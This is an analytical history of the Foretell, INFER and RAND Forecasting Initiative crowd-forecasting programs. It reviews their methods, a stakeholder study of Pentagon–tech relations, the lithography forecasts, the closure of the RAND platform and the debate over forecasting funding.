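Page then chose 19 metrics to represent the factors and outcome measures. Some were events, such as Chinese forces firing on another country's vessel in the South China Sea within six months, and the stakeholders gave a probability for each. For most of the metrics with historical data, the stakeholders chose one of five bands around an exponential smoothing projection. "On trend", for example, ran from the 35th to the 65th percentile of the projection's range, and "above trend" from the 65th to the 90th. The crowd gave exact estimates for the same metrics. By November 4, 2021, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts.

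### Disagreeing about events and disagreeing about what they mean

Two people can disagree about the future of the Pentagon's relationship with technology companies for different reasons. Suppose both think, as 82 percent of the stakeholders did, that Chinese aggression would push the companies toward the Pentagon, but only one expects more aggression. A good forecast can help resolve that disagreement. Now suppose both expect the tech sector to grow, but one thinks richer companies will have more to offer the Pentagon while the other thinks they will need its money less. A forecast of tech revenue can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how growth would affect the relationship.

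The stakeholders mostly agreed about how each factor would affect the relationship. The exception was the strength of the tech sector, which 24 percent thought would help and 29 percent thought would harm. All four who thought it would help were among the ten optimists. Page gives a p-value of 0.07 for this split, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The two groups' forecasts differed significantly for three metrics, and the crowd sided with the less optimistic group on all three.

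| Metric | Expect improvement (10 people) | Expect no change or worse (7 people) | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with only "some" or "very little" confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Annual value of those companies' Defense Department contracts, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

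Siding with the pessimists still meant expecting growth. The five companies' contracts had totaled $878 million in the year to March 2021, so even $1.4 billion would have been an increase of about 60 percent.

These differences explain less of the dispute than they appear to. More contracts were part of what the stakeholders meant by a better relationship, so optimists who forecast more contracts were nearly repeating their original opinion. Page drew no conclusion about the relationship from the revenue forecasts, because the stakeholders disagreed about what a stronger tech sector would mean. On the remaining measure, confidence in the military, the groups were three percentage points apart.

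A negative result may be more useful. Page and Aiken (2021), in the first report on the survey, *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*, found that the stakeholders considered Chinese military aggression the most important factor, but that their forecasts of it did not explain why some were optimistic about the relationship and others were not. Nearly everyone thought that aggression would improve the relationship, yet on one metric, a Chinese seizure of a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea, the optimists gave a lower probability than the pessimists, 13 percent against 21. This result could have shown people who had been arguing about China that China was not the source of their disagreement.

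### Seventeen people and 19 metrics

The sample is very small for this kind of comparison. If the 19 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent level is about 62 percent. The chance of three or more false positives is only about 7 percent, so at least one of the three results is probably real, but it is hard to know which.

The stakeholders' forecasts correlated with their overall optimism at 0.7 for contracts and about 0.5 in absolute value for each of the other two. In a sample of 17, those correlations correspond to p-values of roughly 0.002 and 0.04. A standard correction for 19 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.003, so only the contracts result has a good chance of remaining significant, and that result is the closest to a restatement of the question. Page reports no such correction but calls the study a proof of concept.

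Treating the crowd as an arbiter is also a problem because it had newer information than the stakeholders. It forecast more fundraising by private technology companies than either stakeholder group did, and Page noted that it had probably been influenced by figures showing a 25 percent jump in one quarter, which came out after the stakeholders had answered. The evidence for crowd accuracy also came mostly from questions that resolved within about a year, while many of the questions in this dispute ran to 2023 or 2024.

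### What the new design repaired

The study fixed several weaknesses in the 2020 index. The people in the dispute now decided which factors mattered, although CSET still picked the metrics. Page asked them which way each factor would push the relationship, which is a crude way to estimate what a given event would imply about the larger question. The index had left that step out. The percentile bands have a clear meaning, unlike scores based on the ambiguous "size" of an interval. And nobody had to add up the metrics to name a winning scenario.

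After the March test, CSET said it would fix one problem by closing questions before the periods they covered began. But forecasting on the new questions about revenue and contracts stayed open until halfway through each six-month period.

Page also conceded that some of the factors stakeholders thought critical were hard to measure, including AI regulation, the Pentagon's culture and the obstacles facing new defense contractors. Some of the remaining metrics were chosen partly for convenience. For example, the study tracked where Carnegie Mellon's computer science graduates went to work partly because the university publishes unusually detailed figures.

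### Was the crowd right?

Page and Aiken had said that they would be able to compare the forecasts with the outcomes as questions resolved, but the site never did this for the three significant disagreements. An administrator voided the contracts question after the project lost access to its data from Bloomberg Government. The question on confidence in the military, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of U.S. residents with "very little" or "some* (2021), closed in January 2022 and was also voided, with no reason given. Gallup polls on this every year, so anyone could still score the forecast.

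The revenue question stayed open until August 2022. By then the crowd had lowered its forecast for mid-2024 from $2.3 trillion to $1.94 trillion, with an 80 percent range of $1.36 trillion to $3.34 trillion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021). The stored copy lists the question as awaiting resolution.

The five companies plus Nvidia and Tesla had combined revenue of $2.04 trillion in 2024, according to Voronoi (2025), so the five alone must have taken in less than that in the year to mid-2024. By this approximate check, the crowd had picked the better side in 2021, but its forecast was at least $260 billion too high, as was the pessimists'. The crowd's 2022 revision was much closer.

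The stakeholders' five-year forecasts of the relationship itself reached their end date in 2026, and it is not clear which were right. The Intercept (2026) reported on Pentagon contracts with four AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that called for repeated refinement of the companies' most advanced models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The survey defined improvement as a greater exchange of information, technology and talent. By that definition the contracts support the optimistic forecasts, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic counts against them. Page deliberately kept the definition loose and set no rule for weighing conflicting evidence. The contracts metric would not have settled the question either, because it covered only the five largest companies. It would have included Google's work but not Anthropic's or OpenAI's, although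 both of those companies had employees among the 17 stakeholders.

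## From CSET to Maryland to RAND, and the closure

CSET gave up Foretell in January 2022. On January 31, Russell (2022) told the site's forecasters in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that Foretell was now part of a larger program, INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). Adam Russell was chief scientist at ARLIS, the Defense Department-affiliated laboratory at the University of Maryland, which would run INFER with Cultivate Labs. More than 2,000 people had taken part in Foretell by then. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years to develop two forecasting platforms under Russell's direction.

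The main change was in who chose the questions. CSET's staff had picked most of Foretell's metrics, but Russell wrote that U.S. government policymakers would define INFER's questions and that the answers would directly support policy guidance and decisions about resources. Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* reported that the program also aimed to learn how to get good answers from a large group of people with little training in the subject. Early questions included the price of aluminum on June 1 and whether Republika Srpska would secede from Bosnia. Adam Siegel, co-founder of Cultivate Labs, said every question was a high priority "for someone, somewhere," but the article did not name the officials who wanted the answers.

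Russell had described the public site as one of several the program would operate, and INFER wrote in August 2022 that it was using different platforms for people inside and outside the government. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), looking back on INFER after taking it over, described a public site "with the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future." So INFER probably never opened a classified site at Maryland. It may have had an unclassified one for officials, which would explain the second platform in the grant.

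### What INFER published

INFER regularly published issue reports, which summarized for officials the forecasts that bore on one large question. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists 27 of them between March 2022 and May 2024. The first ten covered technology questions, such as whether the United States would regain a two-generation lead in microelectronics. The other 17, from October 2023 on, were all about Iran or the war in Ukraine. This shift probably happened because policymakers chose the topics, and after it little of the technology focus that CSET had given the site remained in the reports.

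INFER also published monthly regional reports for part of 2023 and five alerts between May 2022 and January 2023. It issued alerts when the crowd's forecast on a question moved sharply, and explained why. Subjects included protests in Russia, Chinese chip production and the Brothers of Italy party.

### What survived of Future Indices

INFER kept the central idea of the 2020 brief, that many small forecasts can inform a large question, but called it "issue decomposition". ARLIS illustrates it with an oil and gas company worried about green trends. Analysts list the "pivotal factors" that could sway the outcome, in this case unfavorable regulation, shifts in energy production and the spread of electric vehicles. They then choose signals for each factor that a crowd can forecast. Page and colleagues had called the factors "predictors" and the signals "metrics".

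INFER did change how it arrived at the list. According to its *Looking back* (2023), INFER held workshops with experts from inside and outside the intelligence and defense agencies to break down two questions about Iran, one on its nuclear weapon capabilities and one on its influence over armed groups. CSET had taken a step in this direction in its Pentagon study by asking the stakeholders which factors mattered.

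ARLIS also promised more than Page and colleagues had. It said that analysts could "recompose" the forecasts to find the likelihood of each factor and ultimately of the outcome. It did not say how, and the calculation requires probabilities that forecasts of the signals don't include. Suppose the crowd's forecasts imply a 60 percent chance that electric vehicles spread quickly. To calculate the chance that the company's profits fall, someone must also estimate how likely a fall is if the vehicles spread quickly, say 70 percent, and if they don't, say 30 percent. The chance is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 percent. With three factors that can each go two ways, someone must estimate the chance of a fall under each of eight combinations, and nobody scores those estimates.

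In practice, INFER seems to have taken a less ambitious approach. Its November 2023 report on Iran's nuclear program used a heatmap to show which way each signal pushed the issue. The heatmap is similar to the "for" and "against" columns in the 2020 brief and avoids false precision in the same way.

The trend departure score seems to have disappeared. CSET had already replaced it with percentile bands in the Pentagon study, and neither INFER nor RAND describes comparing the crowd's forecast with a historical projection. INFER's alerts tracked changes in the crowd's own forecast, so a crowd that expected trade to collapse from the day a question opened would never set off an alert, even though its trend departure would be large.

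Some of the project's labels were still in use after its method was dropped. In early 2026 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's menu still had a "metric-question" tag and a topic for the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. The archived copy of a December 2020 question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020), still places it in a cluster with four others on trade in chips and chipmaking equipment. That question drew 84 forecasts from 63 people, so at least 42 of them forecast only once, which is too little activity for an index meant to track changes in opinion.

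### Cosmic Bazaar

In February 2023 INFER announced a collaboration with Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting program for its own staff. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). The two programs posted the same questions about biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet, and each crowd answered on its own site.

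This was a good way to find out whether government insiders forecast better than the public, or at least differently, but the result never appeared in a usable form. In its year-end review, INFER said it had gained "comparative insight" from the exercise but gave no scores. It was just as vague about an experiment at the Phoenix Challenge, a Defense Department-funded seminar for senior officials and policy experts. INFER reported "striking differences" between the attendees and its own crowd on the immediate risks of AI, without saying which group was more worried.

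### The move to RAND

RAND took over INFER in February 2024, about when a two-year grant from January 2022 would have run out. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $3.4 million over two years to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put it toward the forecasting platform, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*. The site relaunched in September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI).

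*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) counted 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, including INFER's last month at Maryland. The forecasters came from 66 countries, down from 85 in 2023, and the program had 50 pro forecasters, compared with the 85 INFER had selected. RAND's own staff joined the crowd in September, and RAND hired six of the pros to work with its analysts as mentors. The program picks pros for their past accuracy, and they beat the crowd throughout the 2024 season, which suggests that their skill was real and lasting.

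RAND also described who was using the forecasts:

- Its information warfare team wanted a one-year outlook on Russian propaganda in Germany, which had elections coming in 2025.
- Researchers on African security planned to draw on the forecasts in published commentaries.
- An unnamed part of the U.S. government asked about a range of trouble spots, including the South China Sea, Syria and several economies at risk of crisis, as part of an effort to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but severe events.
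- A project on engineered pandemics was preparing questions for 2025.

### The lithography comparison

The best-documented of these uses concerned lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. U.S. export controls keep the most advanced ones out of China. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, wanted to know how soon China could build its own, and in the fall of 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked the crowd two questions. The first was whether, before 2026, a Chinese organization would produce immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, an older but still essential type, that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. The second was whether, before 2030, one would produce extreme-ultraviolet machines, the most advanced type, that could process at least 90.

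In May 2026, RAND published the resulting study, *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. It compares the crowd with a Delphi panel, a group of experts who estimate in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. According to a third-party summary of the same title by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the two groups identified similar factors and the Delphi panel was slightly more accurate.

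That result is weak evidence, because only the first question had reached its deadline, and the answer was almost certainly no. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* cites reports from September 2025 that the leading Chinese immersion machine was still in testing, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. When a single event doesn't happen, the "more accurate" group is the one that gave it a lower probability. If the experts had said 5 percent and the crowd 15, their Brier scores would be 0.0025 and 0.0225, a ninefold difference that could come entirely from the experts being more pessimistic in general.

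RFI stopped taking forecasts on November 30, 2024, 13 months before the first deadline, so forecasters could not use anything they learned in 2025. It had also announced that it would not score these questions, because the people who wanted the answers were interested in a longer horizon. Forecasters therefore lacked the usual reward for careful, honest probabilities.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting research group, said RFI's lithography forecasts were useful but sensitive to wording and gave little reasoning. The first question, for example, set a speed for the machine but no standard for the chips, so a machine good enough only for older 28-nanometer chips might have counted. The group instead asked when Chinese immersion machines would make 7-nanometer chips on a large commercial scale, and took the mid-2030s as its starting point.

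### The closure

In May 2025, RAND (2025) still said the RAND Forecasting Initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions. About 15 months later, the site was a read-only archive, where the initiative now says that the program "has ended and the platform has been shut down." Over seven seasons, starting with Foretell, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, of which the program scored 298.

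RAND gives no date or reason for the closure. The site listed a question that ended on January 1, 2026, and the closure notice was up by August, so the program ended between those dates. The $3.4 million gift would have run out around August 2026 if RAND spent it on schedule. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. The end of the gift or the fund might have contributed to the closure, but no public source connects either to it.

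If Russell's figure of 2,000 and the final 3,433 count people in the same way, fewer than 1,500 new forecasters joined in the last four years or so. Participants wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts. RAND lists the leaderboards and the 298 scored questions as preserved, but not the rationales. This is a loss for research, since officials and analysts were supposed to learn from the forecasters' reasons as well as their numbers.

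RAND still works on forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), published in the same month as the lithography study, proposes fitting forecasts into the methods that intelligence analysts already use, including scenario planning. Scoblic and Tetlock had argued in 2020 for combining forecasts with scenario planning. RAND also presents decomposition as a skill for individual analysts. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko, the most accurate forecaster in one of RFI's small tournaments, describes starting from a historical base rate and then building a quantitative model of the parts.

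### The argument over funding

The closure came during a wider debate about whether forecasting had been worth its funding. In *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) argued that it had not. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, and so had something to lose by making this argument. Abramovitch estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. If that is right, the two grants to INFER and RAND made up about 11 percent of the total, although the post does not mention either program.

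Abramovitch thought that forecasting's supporters had started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on. In Abramovitch's view, a funder can reasonably back a few speculative projects but has to stop if they fail, and after this much spending someone should be able to name a decision that forecasting had improved. Work on other causes had got hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria. Abramovitch also argued that if forecasts were valuable, donors would mostly be paying for answers to important questions, but they had mostly paid for platforms and tools. The post offered a cultural explanation, describing forecasting as an enjoyable game that feels like useful work.

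Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and disclosed that conflict of interest, replied that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions, but that many of the details were confidential. Rosenberg thought it was fair to compare the field with think tanks and other public research, whose benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure, but was uncertain whether forecasting research would prove useful enough. Rosenberg also distinguished the institute's work, which relies on expert panels and direct partnerships with institutions, from online forecasting platforms, so the reply was not a defense of platforms like INFER and RFI.

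Another commenter, who is involved with a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, suggested estimating the value of forecasts from the share of an organization's spending they inform and how much they improve it. RFI's gift came to $1.7 million a year. If its forecasts had informed $100 million of annual spending and made that money 2 percent more effective, they would have been worth $2 million a year, more than the gift. At 1 percent, they would have been worth $1 million, less than the gift. Abramovitch objected that people are very bad at estimating small percentages, and the result here depends on one.

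Meanwhile, forecasts have become much cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). By November, they equaled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Hiring a team of superforecasters to answer such questions had cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. This weakens the case for maintaining a crowd of volunteers. AI helps less with the step that *Future Indices* left out, because, according to Alexander, AI forecasters have yet to prove they can make conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another.

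### Did any forecast change a decision?

No public evidence shows that an official decided anything differently because of a forecast from Foretell, INFER or RFI. When INFER announced its work with Cosmic Bazaar, Russell said both platforms had already had a positive impact on policy, but gave no example. The uses RAND listed for 2024 were contributions to research and general awareness, and several were still only planned.

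Confidentiality could partly explain why INFER gave no example of a forecast influencing policy, since it wrote for people in intelligence and defense, who seldom discuss what persuaded them. But the program had promised its forecasters a direct impact on policy and wrote annual reviews to keep them motivated, and even an anonymous example would have helped with that. The lack of one in more than four years suggests that clear cases were rare.

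Page and colleagues suggested that officials use forecasts to decide when to reopen a question, which would have made such cases easier to find. If an agency had written down in advance that it would review its Iran policy once a certain forecast passed 30 percent, anyone with access could later have checked whether it did. Neither INFER nor RAND describes a customer who agreed to do this.
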